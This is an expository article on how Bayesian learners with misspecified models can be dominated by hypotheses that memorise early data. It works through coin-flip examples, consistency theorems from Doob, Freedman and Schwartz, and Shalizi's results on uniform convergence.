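# How Bayesian learners acquire bad habits: hypotheses that memorise early data, fit it perfectly and then fail

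## How Bayesian updating weighs hypotheses, and where the problem was noticed

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs using evidence. A learner starts with several hypotheses about what produces the observations and gives each a probability. Each new observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. Over a long run of data, belief very often settles on the true hypothesis, or on the best one available if none is true. But each update depends only on how well the hypotheses predicted the data, so one that fits the early data for a poor reason, such as having memorised them, can hold most of the probability until its predictions go wrong. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2009), in the essay *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace*, described this as a Bayesian learner acquiring bad habits. The problem concerns both probability theory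 and epistemology because it bears on how far anyone can trust the rule to lead to the truth.

### Two hypotheses about a coin

In this literature, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. For coin flips, it assigns a probability to every possible sequence of heads and tails, however long. A learner might consider two hypotheses, one on which the coin is fair and a rival on which each flip lands heads with probability 0.9. Before any flips, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, say one half. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior weight by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, giving the posterior weights.

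Suppose the first flip lands heads. Heads has probability 0.5 under the fair coin and 0.9 under the rival, so the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.357 for the fair coin and 0.643 for the rival. If the second flip lands tails, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.1, and the weights become 0.735 for the fair coin and 0.265 for the rival. The final weights are the same whether the learner updates after each flip or once at the end.

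Suppose the coin is actually fair. The likelihood ratio of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data, divided by the probability the true process assigned to them. Each head multiplies the rival's ratio by 1.8 and each tail multiplies it by 0.2, so one head and one tail together multiply it by 0.36. After ten heads and ten tails, the ratio is 0.36 to the tenth power, or about 1/27,000. A learner who started out 99 per cent sure of the rival would now give it a probability of less than half a per cent.

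Luck can delay this. If 15 of the 20 flips were heads, the rival would be ahead by about 2 to 1, and a fair coin produces 15 or more heads about one time in fifty. After 100 flips the rival needs at least 74 heads to be ahead, and the chance of that is below one in a million.

### Surprise per observation

Logarithms turn these products into sums, which makes the long run easier to see. The surprise of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave it, and its unit is the nat. Someone who knows that the coin is fair has a surprise of 0.693 nats at every flip, and no amount of further learning will reduce it. This irreducible average is the entropy rate of the process. Someone who believes the rival has a surprise of only 0.105 nats at a head but 2.303 at a tail, which averages 1.204 on a fair coin. The excess, 0.511 nats a flip, is the relative entropy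 rate of the rival, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate. Over 20 flips it adds up to 10.2 nats, and e to the power 10.2 is again about 27,000. (The "average" here is an average of logarithms. It describes the typical run of flips.)

The general definition covers observations that depend on one another. In Shalizi (2009), *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, the technical paper that the essay accompanied, the relative entropy rate h of a hypothesis is the limit, as the number of observations t grows, of

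(1/t) × the expected value of ln(p / f),

where p is the probability that the true process gives the first t observations and f is the probability that the hypothesis gives them. Consider a "sticky" coin, which repeats its last result with probability 0.9. As a hypothesis about a fair coin it has the same rate as the rival, 0.511 nats a flip, although in the long run it predicts as many heads as tails. What counts is how well a hypothesis forecasts each observation from the ones before it.

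For a wide class of processes, the observed average (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, divided by t) tends to −h with probability 1. A hypothesis with relative entropy rate h should therefore lose weight like exp(−th), and most of what follows depends on this expectation.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a misspecified learner, meaning one for which none of the hypotheses is the true process. If the coin is fair but the learner has only considered heads-probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the first has a rate of 0.020 nats a flip and the second 0.511. The worse hypothesis falls behind the better one at the difference between these rates, 0.490 nats a flip, so after a typical 20 flips it is behind by a factor of about 18,000. With a great many hypotheses, the learner adds up many shrinking quantities, and the slowest to shrink should dominate the sum. Shalizi qualifies this step with "roughly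 speaking", and then needs four further assumptions to make it true.

### When belief finds the truth

Statisticians call a Bayesian learner consistent if, as data accumulate, the posterior weight in every neighbourhood of the true process, however small, tends to 1. For a coin of unknown bias, this means that belief concentrates in ever narrower intervals around the real probability of heads. The learner is consistent in this case exactly when the prior gives some weight to every interval around that probability, as Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*.

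The American probabilist Joseph Doob presented the first general theorem at a colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948 and published it in 1949. *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009) recounts that he offered it as an application of martingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value always equals the present one. A learner's successive estimates of an unknown quantity form such a sequence, which must converge under mild conditions. Doob used this to show that if the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's prior, the posterior concentrates on it with probability 1.

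Doob's theorem covers only truths drawn "from the learner's own prior", so consistency may fail on a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability zero, and that set can be enormous. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme example of an agent who is certain from the start that a parameter equals 0. The agent will never learn any other value, but the theorem still holds because every other value has prior probability zero. The theorem also gives no way to tell whether a particular truth is among the exceptions, which is the main criticism in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025). Shalizi interprets the theorem as a fact about each Bayesian's opinions, namely that they are convinced in advance that they will converge on the truth.

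This objection is weaker when a model has a few parameters and the prior spreads weight over all their values, because the exceptional set is then small in the ordinary sense too, as *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) points out. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) defends the theorem as an extremely easy way to get consistency almost everywhere for many models in practical use. The objection is strong only when the space of hypotheses has infinitely many dimensions, but that includes the space of all distributions over sequences of coin flips if the flips may depend on one another.

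Bayesian updating does fail in such spaces. David Freedman showed this in 1963 with whole-number observations drawn independently from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 (the number of tries until a first success, when each try succeeds one time in four). He built a prior that gave positive weight to every open neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior converged to certainty that the parameter was 3/4. Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore took a prior of a kind that practising Bayesians had proposed for locating the centre of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the estimate swings forever between two wrong values on either side of the centre, while the mean or median of the measurements would converge to the centre. They concluded that in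 problems with many dimensions, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

They did not think this refuted Bayesian inference. In their view, a statistician who really holds a sharp prior should use it, and may ignore failures on a set to which that prior gives probability zero. They were criticising statisticians who pick a prior for mathematical convenience and expect the data to correct it.

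Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gave two conditions under which a prior is safe when the data are independent draws from one distribution, and later work has built on them. The first, now known as Kullback–Leibler support, is that the prior gives positive weight to every small relative-entropy neighbourhood of the truth. This is a stronger requirement than Freedman's prior met, since two distributions can be close in the ordinary topological sense and still have a large relative entropy. The second is that some statistical test can tell the truth apart from all the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood, with error rates that go to zero uniformly over them.

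Schwartz's proof compares two integrated likelihoods, which are averages of the likelihood over a set of hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Both are measured relative to the likelihood under the truth. The existence of the test forces the average over distant hypotheses to shrink exponentially at some definite rate. The average over hypotheses very near the truth shrinks more slowly than any exponential rate, so the posterior concentrates near the truth. The second condition restrains the distant hypotheses as a group, because it is not enough for the likelihood ratio of each one to shrink eventually.

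If such a test exists, a non-Bayesian could also use it to find the truth. In *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008), a running notebook on this literature, Shalizi observes that proofs of Bayesian consistency usually rest on assumptions of this sort, under which other methods converge too.

### From natural selection to bad habits

Shalizi had not planned to work on this problem. According to the essay, the work began in the spring of 2003 at a statistics seminar in Ann Arbor, where the computer scientist Yoav Freund spoke about averaging the predictions of many classifiers, with each classifier's weight falling exponentially with the number of its errors. Shalizi noticed that a very large genetic algorithm, a program that copies its better candidate solutions more often than its worse ones, would behave the same way without mutation or crossing. The next day it became clear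 that the same was true of Bayes's rule, with likelihood in place of errors.

The formal link is the replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection. A population contains several types, and the fitness of a type is the average number of descendants that each of its members leaves. If w is the present share of a type in the population, f its fitness and F the average fitness of the whole population, then its share in the next generation is

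w′ = w × f / F.

Types with above-average fitness gain share and the others lose it. Bayes's rule works the same way, with hypotheses in place of types, posterior weight in place of share, and the probability that a hypothesis gave to the latest observation in place of fitness. The first flip of the coin above corresponds to one generation. The fair coin has fitness 0.5 and the rival has 0.9, so the average is 0.7 and the rival's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 0.643. A tail would favour the fair coin, just as a change of weather can favour a different type.

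The same equation, the replicator equation, also appears in the study of learning by reward. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from early research on animal learning, holds roughly that creatures do more of what has worked and less of what has not. Several groups, including Börgers and Sarin in 1997 and Sato and Crutchfield in 2003, have derived the replicator equation as a limiting case of such reinforcement. This is why Shalizi remarks that Bayesian updating is also "something like habit formation". In both processes, the current strength of a hypothesis or habit depends on its accumulated past success, so one that has done well for a long time needs a correspondingly bad run before another displaces it.

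The analogy with natural selection has limits, which Shalizi's appendix on the replicator equation sets out. In biology, the fitness of a type often depends on how common it is, as when a predator thrives only while it is rare. A hypothesis's fitness is the probability it gives the next observation, which is the same whether it holds one per cent of the learner's belief or ninety-nine, so Bayesian updating is an especially simple case of the equation. Bayesian updating also lacks variation, which Darwin and Wallace's mechanism combined with selection. It only reweights the hypotheses that were there at the start, and one that begins with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the data. A hypothesis whose weight has become tiny can still recover if its rivals start to fail.

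Shalizi at first saw no use for the analogy and set it aside. At a workshop in Lyon that summer, he realised that the relative entropy rate should act as fitness in the long run, with the lowest rate as the highest peak, even for dependent data and even when every hypothesis was wrong. By the end of the summer he had theorems showing that posterior density vanishes everywhere except at the peaks, at a rate equal to the difference in fitness, and that posterior weight as a whole concentrates on the peaks.

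If the theorems were right, Bayesian updating would always be consistent, and Freedman and Diaconis had shown that it is not. Shalizi put the work away again and only later found the mistake. The explicit assumption, that each hypothesis taken singly would eventually show its true relative entropy rate, was harmless. But the proofs also relied on an unstated assumption that a hypothesis with a very high relative entropy rate could not also take very long to show it. This ruled out very bad hypotheses that look good for a long time, such as one that has memorised the observations so far. Shalizi did not find a condition to replace that assumption until the summer of 2008, and the paper appeared the following year.

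## A hypothesis that memorises the data: how it gains weight and how it loses it

The hypotheses that Shalizi's first proofs had overlooked are easy to construct. Each one assigns probability 1 to the first n observations repeated in order forever, and probability 0 to every other sequence. If the first five flips of a coin are heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, the memorising hypothesis assigns probability 1 to those five results repeating forever. However long the record is, some hypothesis in this family fits it perfectly. Shalizi uses the family to show how a very bad hypothesis can dominate the likelihood.

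### Exact repetition

Suppose a learner is considering two hypotheses about a fair coin. One is that the coin is fair. The other is a memorising hypothesis with a stored string of 100 flips and prior odds of one to a million. Suppose the first 100 flips match the string exactly. Each flip has probability 1/2 under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1 under the memorising hypothesis, so each flip doubles the odds in its favour. After 10 flips, the odds are still about a thousand to one in favour of the fair coin. After 20 flips they are about level, since 2^20 is a little over a million. After 40 flips the memorising hypothesis is ahead by about a million to one, and after 100 by about 10^24 to one.

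A hypothesis that has memorised the flips of a fair coin doubles its odds against the fair-coin hypothesis with each flip. No rival can gain faster, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. In logarithms, the gain is 0.693 nats a flip, which is the coin's entropy rate. For other processes too, a hypothesis that fits the record perfectly gains on the true one at the entropy rate, so it gains fastest when the data are noisiest. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy rate of 0.325 nats, so the memorising hypothesis would typically need 43 flips, instead of 20, to overcome prior odds of a million to one against it.

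At flip 101 the stored string starts again, so the hypothesis requires flip 101 to equal flip 1. With a fair coin, the two match half the time. When they differ, the hypothesis has given probability 0 to something that happened. Its weight drops to zero, even though the odds had been 10^24 to one in its favour, and Bayes's rule can never restore it. The first mismatch takes two flips on average, and only about one run in a thousand gets through ten more flips without one.

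Such a hypothesis fits the first 100 flips perfectly, but Shalizi points out that its relative entropy rate is infinite, except in special cases such as a process that actually repeats the string. An outcome with probability zero under the hypothesis carries infinite surprise, and one such outcome with a positive chance of occurring is enough to make the average infinite, which is the worst possible long-run rate.

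The example depends on a coincidence. The prior gave a weight of one in a million to one of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible strings of 100 flips, and the coin then produced that string. A fair coin would do this about once in 10^30 runs. In three quarters of runs, the first or second flip would refute the hypothesis, and considering it would have done the learner no harm. The other coin examples in this section also assume that the prior happened to favour the string that occurred. How often this happens depends on how the prior divides its weight among the possible strings.

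When someone writes down the string after seeing the data, it is easy to forget how unlikely a match would have been beforehand. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called a hypothesis made this way a "sure-thing hypothesis". Schiffels (2017) illustrates it with 100 flips, of which 55 were heads. A fair coin has a probability of 0.048 of giving 55 heads in any order, but only about 8 × 10^−31 of giving the exact order observed. The sure-thing hypothesis gives that order probability 1. Schiffels would set the prior probability of such a hypothesis to zero. That is a natural choice for someone testing a single finished data set and looking for a sensible alternative to the fair coin. Shalizi's learner, however, had the hypothesis in its prior from the start and keeps receiving data.

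A sure-thing hypothesis about 100 flips does not specify what happens from flip 101 onwards, and its later odds depend on how one fills that gap. If it predicts that the same string will repeat, a fair coin refutes it within a few flips. If it instead treats the coin as fair from flip 101 onwards, it keeps its odds of 10^24 to one over the fair-coin hypothesis forever, because the two now make identical predictions and no further flip can separate them. It also does no harm from then on, since a large lead is dangerous only when the hypothesis predicts badly.

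In a longer example from Shalizi's essay, a model matches the data perfectly for 13,127 observations, then turns out to have memorised them and to repeat them for ever. If the data were fair coin flips, the likelihood ratio in the model's favour at that point would be about 4 × 10^3,951, so a prior weight of one part in 10^3,951 would have been enough to put it ahead. When this model fails, Shalizi adds, there is always another that memorised the first 26,254 observations.

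By the time the first model fails, the second has already gained weight. As an example with smaller numbers, suppose the learner has a third hypothesis, which stores 200 flips and has a prior weight of one in a billion, and the coin goes on to match all 200. Both memorising hypotheses fit perfectly up to flip 100, so the shorter one stays a thousand times more probable than the longer one, as it was in the prior. But the longer one has also been gaining on the fair coin, and by flip 100 it is about 10^21 times more probable than the fair coin. As soon as a flip refutes the shorter hypothesis, the longer one takes over nearly all the learner's belief. The learner goes from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in another, without believing in between that the coin is fair. This lasts until shortly after flip 200, when a hypothesis that stores even more flips may take over.

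### Repetition with errors

Bad habits, in the words of the essay, "just need to seem like good ideas at first", but people also keep them up long after they have stopped working. A hypothesis that vanishes at its first mistake is therefore not much like a habit. The softened memorising hypothesis can persist as habits do. It also stores a string, but it gives each symbol a small chance of differing from that string, so no single mistake can refute it.

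Suppose the string has 1,000 flips, the allowance for error is 1 per cent, and the learner starts with equal weight on the softened hypothesis and the fair coin. Each match has probability 0.99 under the softened hypothesis and 0.5 under the fair coin, so it raises the log odds of the softened hypothesis by ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.683 nats. After 1,000 matches the log odds are 683 nats, or roughly 10^297 to one. Without the allowance for error they would be 693 nats, only 10 higher.

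From flip 1,001 on, the fair coin's flips match the repeated string only half the time. The memorising hypothesis still gains 0.683 nats on each match, but it loses ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.912 nats, on each miss. It loses 1.61 nats a flip on average, which erases a lead of 683 nats in about 423 flips.

For most of that time, the posterior weights barely reflect the hypothesis's failure. After 400 flips of failing, the string has typically been wrong about 200 times, when the hypothesis allowed for about 4 errors, yet the odds in its favour are still around 10^16 to one. Its weight then collapses quickly, falling from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about six flips at the average rate of loss.

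This happens because Bayes's rule compares the hypotheses on the whole record, including the flips before the recent ones. The likelihood of the softened hypothesis depends on the total number of misses, wherever they fall. Against a fair coin, with equal priors, it stays ahead as long as misses make up less than 14.9 per cent of all the flips so far. At flip 1,400 there are about 200 misses, or 14.3 per cent. A record with the same 200 misses scattered evenly through it would be decent evidence for a partly reliable pattern. The learner treats the two records alike because both of its hypotheses assume that the string's reliability never changes, so neither describes a string that was perfect for 1,000 flips and worthless afterwards.

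The calculation works for any stored length n and any allowance for error e below one half. Against a fair coin:

lead = ln(prior odds) + n × ln((1 − e) / 0.5)

loss per flip = ½ × ln(0.5 / e) + ½ × ln(0.5 / (1 − e))

delay = lead / loss per flip

The prior odds compare the softened hypothesis with the fair coin. The softened hypothesis's loss per flip is its relative entropy rate, measured relative to the truth. If the hypothesis that catches up is not the truth either, the loss per flip is the difference between the two hypotheses' rates.

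When observations are independent, the log odds follow a random walk, as *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) notes for a different problem, finding the best of several options by trying them out. Normally the walk drifts against a false hypothesis from the first observation. For the softened hypothesis, the first n steps all go up, because the string contains exactly the flips that occurred. The usual downward drift begins only at step n + 1, when the log odds are already high.

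The delay depends on a random walk, so it varies from run to run. In the example, it averages 423 flips, with a standard deviation of about 29.

With equal priors, the delay is proportional to the length of the string, n, and for an allowance of 1 per cent it is 0.42n. A learner who had matched a string for a year of daily flips would therefore keep favouring it for about five months after it began to fail. Unequal priors change the delay little when the string is long. Prior odds of one to a million reduce the lead of 683 nats by 13.8 and shorten the delay by nine flips.

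The size of the allowance makes far more difference, as these figures for a string of 1,000 flips and equal priors show:

| Allowance for error | Lead after 1,000 matches (nats) | Average loss per flip afterwards (nats) | Flips of failure before the fair coin catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 692 | 2.76 | 251 |
| 1% | 683 | 1.61 | 423 |
| 10% | 588 | 0.511 | 1,151 |
| 30% | 336 | 0.087 | 3,860 |
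| 40% | 182 | 0.020 | 8,930 |
| 45% | 95 | 0.005 | 18,970 |

With an allowance of 30 per cent, the lead is about half as large as with 1 per cent, but it lasts nine times as long. The lead from the year of daily flips would take nearly four years to undo, give or take a few months.

This happens because the loss shrinks faster than the lead as the hypothesis becomes vaguer. If the allowance is one half minus d, then d measures how far the hypothesis departs from a fair coin. For small d, each stored flip adds about 2d nats to the lead, while each later flip removes about 2d² on average. The delay is therefore about n/d flips. Halving d halves the lead but cuts the loss to a quarter, so the delay doubles. The hypothesis favours the correct outcome on each of the first 1,000 flips, so it gains each time. Afterwards it favours the correct outcome only about half the time, so its gains and losses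 nearly cancel, leaving a small average loss of order d².

The vaguer hypothesis also does less damage. With an allowance of 30 per cent, it forecasts a fair coin with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which adds an average of 0.087 nats of surprise per flip, against 1.61 for forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01. The total extra surprise over the whole delay is smaller too. This total equals the hypothesis's lead, because the fair coin catches up exactly when the lead is gone. It is 336 nats over 3,860 flips with the 30 per cent allowance, and 683 nats over 423 flips with the 1 per cent allowance. At an allowance of 50 per cent, the hypothesis is the same as the fair coin, so it has no lead and adds no surprise.

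A hypothesis that allows for more error also gains weight more slowly. Starting from odds of one to a million, a hypothesis with a 1 per cent allowance needs about 20 matches to become as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and one with a 45 per cent allowance needs 145.

These delays assume that the fair coin is the only alternative. Suppose the learner also has a softened hypothesis that stores 2,000 flips, with the same 1 per cent allowance and a prior weight a billion times smaller than the first one's, and suppose the coin matches all 2,000 stored flips. From flip 1,001 on, the longer hypothesis gains 2.30 nats a flip on the shorter one and overtakes it after about nine flips. The learner soon abandons the shorter hypothesis but is no nearer to believing in the fair coin. At flip 2,000 the longer hypothesis is 1,345 nats ahead of the fair coin, and it will take about 830 more flips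 of poor predictions to lose that lead.

### Starting anywhere in the cycle

Two technical restrictions prevent the learner in Shalizi's worked example from considering the hypothesis that memorises the data exactly. The learner's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the last few observations fix the probabilities of the next one. Each chain must be stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same whenever observation begins, and no transition can have probability zero. The memorising hypothesis breaks the first rule because it starts at a definite place in the string, and the second because it makes most continuations impossible.

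Shalizi shows that neither rule gives much protection. The hypothesis becomes stationary if it starts with equal probability at any of the t places in the cycle of t stored observations. It then gives the observed record a likelihood of 1/t instead of 1. For 1,000 flips this lowers its log-likelihood by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, out of the 693 that separate a perfect fit from a fair coin. Nearly all of the loss comes at the beginning. The first flip is consistent with about half of the 1,000 possible starting places, the second with about half of those, and after ten flips or so only one or two places remain. Until then the hypothesis does about as well as the fair coin. Afterwards its odds almost double with every flip, as before. In the earlier example with 100 stored flips, a random start would reduce the final odds from 10^24 to 10^22.

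The other rule is to soften the hypothesis, which Shalizi does by allowing a small probability ι, at each place in the cycle, that the process does not move on to the next place. Over the first t observations, this lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to ιt. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 flips, ιt is 10, which matches the 10 nats in the softened coin example. In the long run, when the cycle keeps failing, the log-likelihood is of order t × log ι, a large negative number for small ι. Adding a random start to the softened coin example lowers the lead from 683 to 676 nats and the delay from 423 to 419 flips.

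The data in Shalizi's example come from the "even process", which is more structured than coin flips. It produces a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length and the zeros in blocks of any length. Its entropy rate is two thirds of a bit (0.46 nats) per observation, so after 1,000 observations the true process typically has a likelihood of around 2^−667, while the stationary repeating hypothesis has a likelihood of about 2^−10. Even if the learner's hypotheses include the true process, only the prior could keep the repeating hypothesis from outweighing it at that point.

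If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, their order carries no information, so a hypothesis has no sequence to memorise, but it can still fit the values too closely. Walker, Lijoi and Prunster (2005), in *Data tracking and the understanding of Bayesian consistency*, study learners who estimate a probability density from such draws. They trace consistency to the prior weight of a "pathological" set of densities. These are close to the true density in the weak sense (roughly, they give nearly the same averages for smooth quantities) but far from it in Hellinger distance, which compares the densities point by point. If the true density is smooth, a density made of many narrow spikes can meet both conditions. Analysing these sets leads Walker and colleagues to what they call data tracking, which is related to memorising, although a spiky density does not imply that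 the data will repeat.

### The same delay without memorising

The formula for the delay does not depend on where the lead came from. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found the same pattern with two ordinary models of English text, run on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the one before it and the other from the two before it. The two-character model is better in the end, but it has many more probabilities to learn, so the simpler model predicts better for roughly the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of about 40,000 bits.

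A learner who averages the two models by posterior weight keeps predicting like the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the other makes up its deficit. Over the 210,000 characters before that point, the better model gains 40,000 bits, or 0.19 bits a character, but the learner doesn't benefit. Van Erven and colleagues call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. Both models are reasonable ways to predict the text, though the paper notes that they are crude and reports the same effect in experiments with more realistic ones.

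They argue that ordinary Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is best at every sample size. They instead put the prior on strategies for switching between models, each of which specifies which model to use and when to change. Bayes's rule then updates the weights of these strategies as usual. On the novel, the resulting forecasts follow the simpler model at first and the better one almost as soon as it starts to predict better. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the same method to combine classifiers, also because under ordinary averaging a larger model's posterior weight is too low for the learner to use it as soon as it becomes the better predictor.

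The coin example shows why this works so fast. One switching strategy uses the softened memorising hypothesis for the first 1,000 flips and the fair coin after that. It gains the full lead of 683 nats and avoids the later losses. Even if its prior probability is a million times smaller than that of the never-switching strategy, it takes the lead about nine flips after the memorising hypothesis starts to fail, instead of 423.

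Research on decision making reaches a similar result by assuming that the world may change. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, compare an observer who takes the correct answer to be fixed with one who knows that it sometimes switches. The log odds can grow without limit for the first observer but level off for the second, who discounts old evidence.

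Their equations can be used to compare the fair coin with the softened memorising hypothesis, given a 1 per cent allowance for misses and a 1 per cent chance before each flip that the process changes from one to the other. The odds in favour of the memorising hypothesis then never rise much above 97 to one, however long the run of matches. The first miss brings them down to about even, and an immediate second miss puts the fair coin ahead by about 50 to one.

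The drawback is that this learner's confidence has a ceiling, even when the answer never changes. The switching method of van Erven and colleagues avoids this drawback. They prove that it still settles on a true model with probability 1, under conditions only slightly stronger than the usual ones. Neither approach helps against a longer memorising hypothesis that has not yet failed, because nothing in its record would make a learner switch away from it.

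## Why slow convergence lets very bad hypotheses survive

A hypothesis that has memorised the data so far fits that data as well as possible, but it also has an infinite relative entropy rate, which is the worst possible. This can happen because the rate is the limit of the average log likelihood ratio per observation as the number of observations grows. The definition does not limit how many observations a given hypothesis may need before its average approaches the rate.

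### A limit with no deadline

If a coin is fair, the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 0.6 has a relative entropy rate of 0.0204 nats per flip, so its average log likelihood ratio against the truth converges to −0.0204. After 100 flips, the standard deviation of this average is about 0.020, and the false hypothesis still fits the data better than the truth in about one run in seven. After 10,000 flips, the standard deviation is 0.002.

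For a hypothesis that has memorised the first 100 flips, the curve stays flat at +0.693 until the first mismatch, soon after flip 100, then drops to minus infinity and stays there. For one that has memorised the first million flips, the curve stays flat for a million flips before it drops. The two curves have the same limit and are identical for the first 100 flips.

A softened memorising hypothesis has no sudden drop, but it also converges slowly. With a 1 per cent allowance for error, its curve stays at +0.683 until the string ends, then bends down towards −1.61. It takes about 23 times as many flips as the string contains to come within 0.1 nats of that limit, or about 23,000 flips for a string of 1,000.

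Which strings are slow depends on the data. A single string chosen in advance would rarely cause a learner trouble, but problems start when the learner has so many strings that some match whatever the coin does.

### What convergence of each hypothesis implies

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that posterior weight gathers at the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy when observations are independent, but their proof needs conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model. Shalizi begins his paper by working out how much can be proved without such conditions.

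It starts from three assumptions. Assumption 1 is technical and lets us average likelihood ratios over hypotheses. Under Assumption 2, every hypothesis has a relative entropy rate, which may be infinite. Under Assumption 3, the average log likelihood ratio of each hypothesis tends to minus that rate with probability 1. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past likelihood were no guide to future results.

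Let h* be the lowest rate among the learner's hypotheses, ignoring any set of them with prior weight zero. Lemma 3 puts a floor under the integrated likelihood, measured relative to the truth. For any small margin ε, the integrated likelihood falls below

exp(−t(h* + ε))

only finitely often. The proof uses only the hypotheses whose rate is within ε/2 of h*. Together they have some positive prior weight, and each of their likelihood ratios shrinks more slowly than the floor does. A standard result about limits of averages, Fatou's lemma, extends this to their average, and the remaining hypotheses can only add to the total.

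Theorem 1 follows quickly. By Bayes's rule,

ln(posterior weight) / t = ln(prior weight) / t + ln(likelihood ratio) / t − ln(integrated likelihood) / t.

As t grows, the prior term vanishes and the likelihood-ratio term tends to −h, where h is the hypothesis's rate. By Lemma 3, the last term adds at most h* in the limit, so the left-hand side is at most h* − h in the limit. Every hypothesis whose rate exceeds the lowest rate, h*, therefore loses posterior weight exponentially, at a rate of at least h − h*, which is infinite for an exact memorising hypothesis.

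For a learner with finitely many hypotheses, it is enough that each bad hypothesis loses its weight, because their total weight then goes to zero too. With infinitely many, the total can stay large even as each hypothesis's weight goes to zero, as long as others gain weight while earlier ones lose it. Ruling this out would require an upper bound on the integrated likelihood as well as the lower bound, and the three assumptions do not provide an upper bound. With enough hypotheses, Shalizi writes, "the slowest pointwise convergence rates can be pushed arbitrarily low".

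### Converging one at a time and converging together

Pointwise convergence means that for each hypothesis there is a time after which its average stays within a chosen margin of its limit. This time can differ between hypotheses. Convergence is uniform if one time works for all of them.

Powers of numbers show the difference. For any x between 0 and 1, x^t goes to zero as t grows. At t = 1,000, 0.9^t is about 10^−46, but 0.9999^t is still 0.905. However large t is, x^t is still close to 1 if x is close enough to 1. For x between 0 and 0.99, convergence is uniform, because x^t is never larger than 0.99^t.

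Shalizi proves in Lemma 6 that uniform convergence would give the missing upper bound on the integrated likelihood. Suppose that after some time t, every hypothesis in a set has a time-averaged log-likelihood ratio within ε of its limit. Each likelihood ratio is then at most exp(−t(h − ε)), where h is that hypothesis's own rate. The average over the set cannot exceed its largest member, so the integrated likelihood shrinks at least as fast as the lowest rate in the set minus ε.

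Convergence is always uniform over a finite set of hypotheses, because one can wait for the slowest. But there are infinitely many memorising hypotheses, and none of them is the slowest. After any number of flips, whatever the outcomes, some hypothesis with a longer memorised string has matched every flip so far, and its average is still +0.693.

Lemma 2 in the same paper shows that, with probability 1, almost all the hypotheses converge in the same run of data. Shalizi explains that this pointwise convergence is still not uniform, because the hypotheses can converge at speeds ranging from instantaneous to arbitrarily slow.

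### A family that outlasts its members

In one example, a learner gives half the prior weight to the 0.6 coin and half to a family of memorising hypotheses. Within the family, strings of length n get a share of 1/(n(n+1)), which is a half for strings of one flip, a sixth for two, a twelfth for three and so on, adding up to 1. The learner has no reason to prefer one string of a given length to another, so it divides each share evenly among the 2^n strings of that length. The coin is actually fair, but the fair coin is not among the hypotheses, so the lowest rate available is the 0.6 coin's 0.0204.

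After t flips, take the strings of some length n that is at least t. A fraction 2^−t of them agree with the record, because the first t symbols must be right and the rest can be anything. Each of these has a likelihood ratio of 2^t, since it gave the record probability 1 and the fair coin gave it 2^−t. The two factors cancel, so the strings of length n together still contribute 1/(n(n+1)), exactly as they did before the first flip. Adding up all the lengths from t onwards gives

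1/(t(t+1)) + 1/((t+1)(t+2)) + … = 1/t,

because each term equals 1/n − 1/(n+1) and everything cancels except the first 1/t. This total is exact and does not depend on how the coin falls. The coin has refuted nearly all the strings shorter than t. A few recent ones may have survived past their end by luck, which adds slightly to the family's total.

The likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin typically falls like exp(−0.0204t). An exponential like this eventually drops below 1/t, but here that typically takes about 275 flips.

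| Flips | Likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin | Total for strings at least as long as the record | Posterior weight of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 23% |
| 275 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.00028 | 0.0025 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^−9 | 0.001 | 99.9999% |

The table assumes that the 0.6 coin loses exactly its average amount at every flip, but real runs vary. At flip 275 the log likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin has a standard deviation of 3.4 nats, which is enough to move the crossing by a couple of hundred flips in either direction. By flip 1,000 the family typically leads by about 700,000 to 1. The 0.6 coin is ahead at that point only if at least 534 of the flips were heads, which happens in about one run in sixty.

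The flips eventually refute every string in the family, as Theorem 1 requires. At flip 1,000, half of the family's weight is on strings of fewer than 2,000 flips, all of which will have been refuted soon after flip 2,000. This only halves the family's total, from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. Over the same 1,000 flips, the likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin typically falls by a factor of about 700 million.

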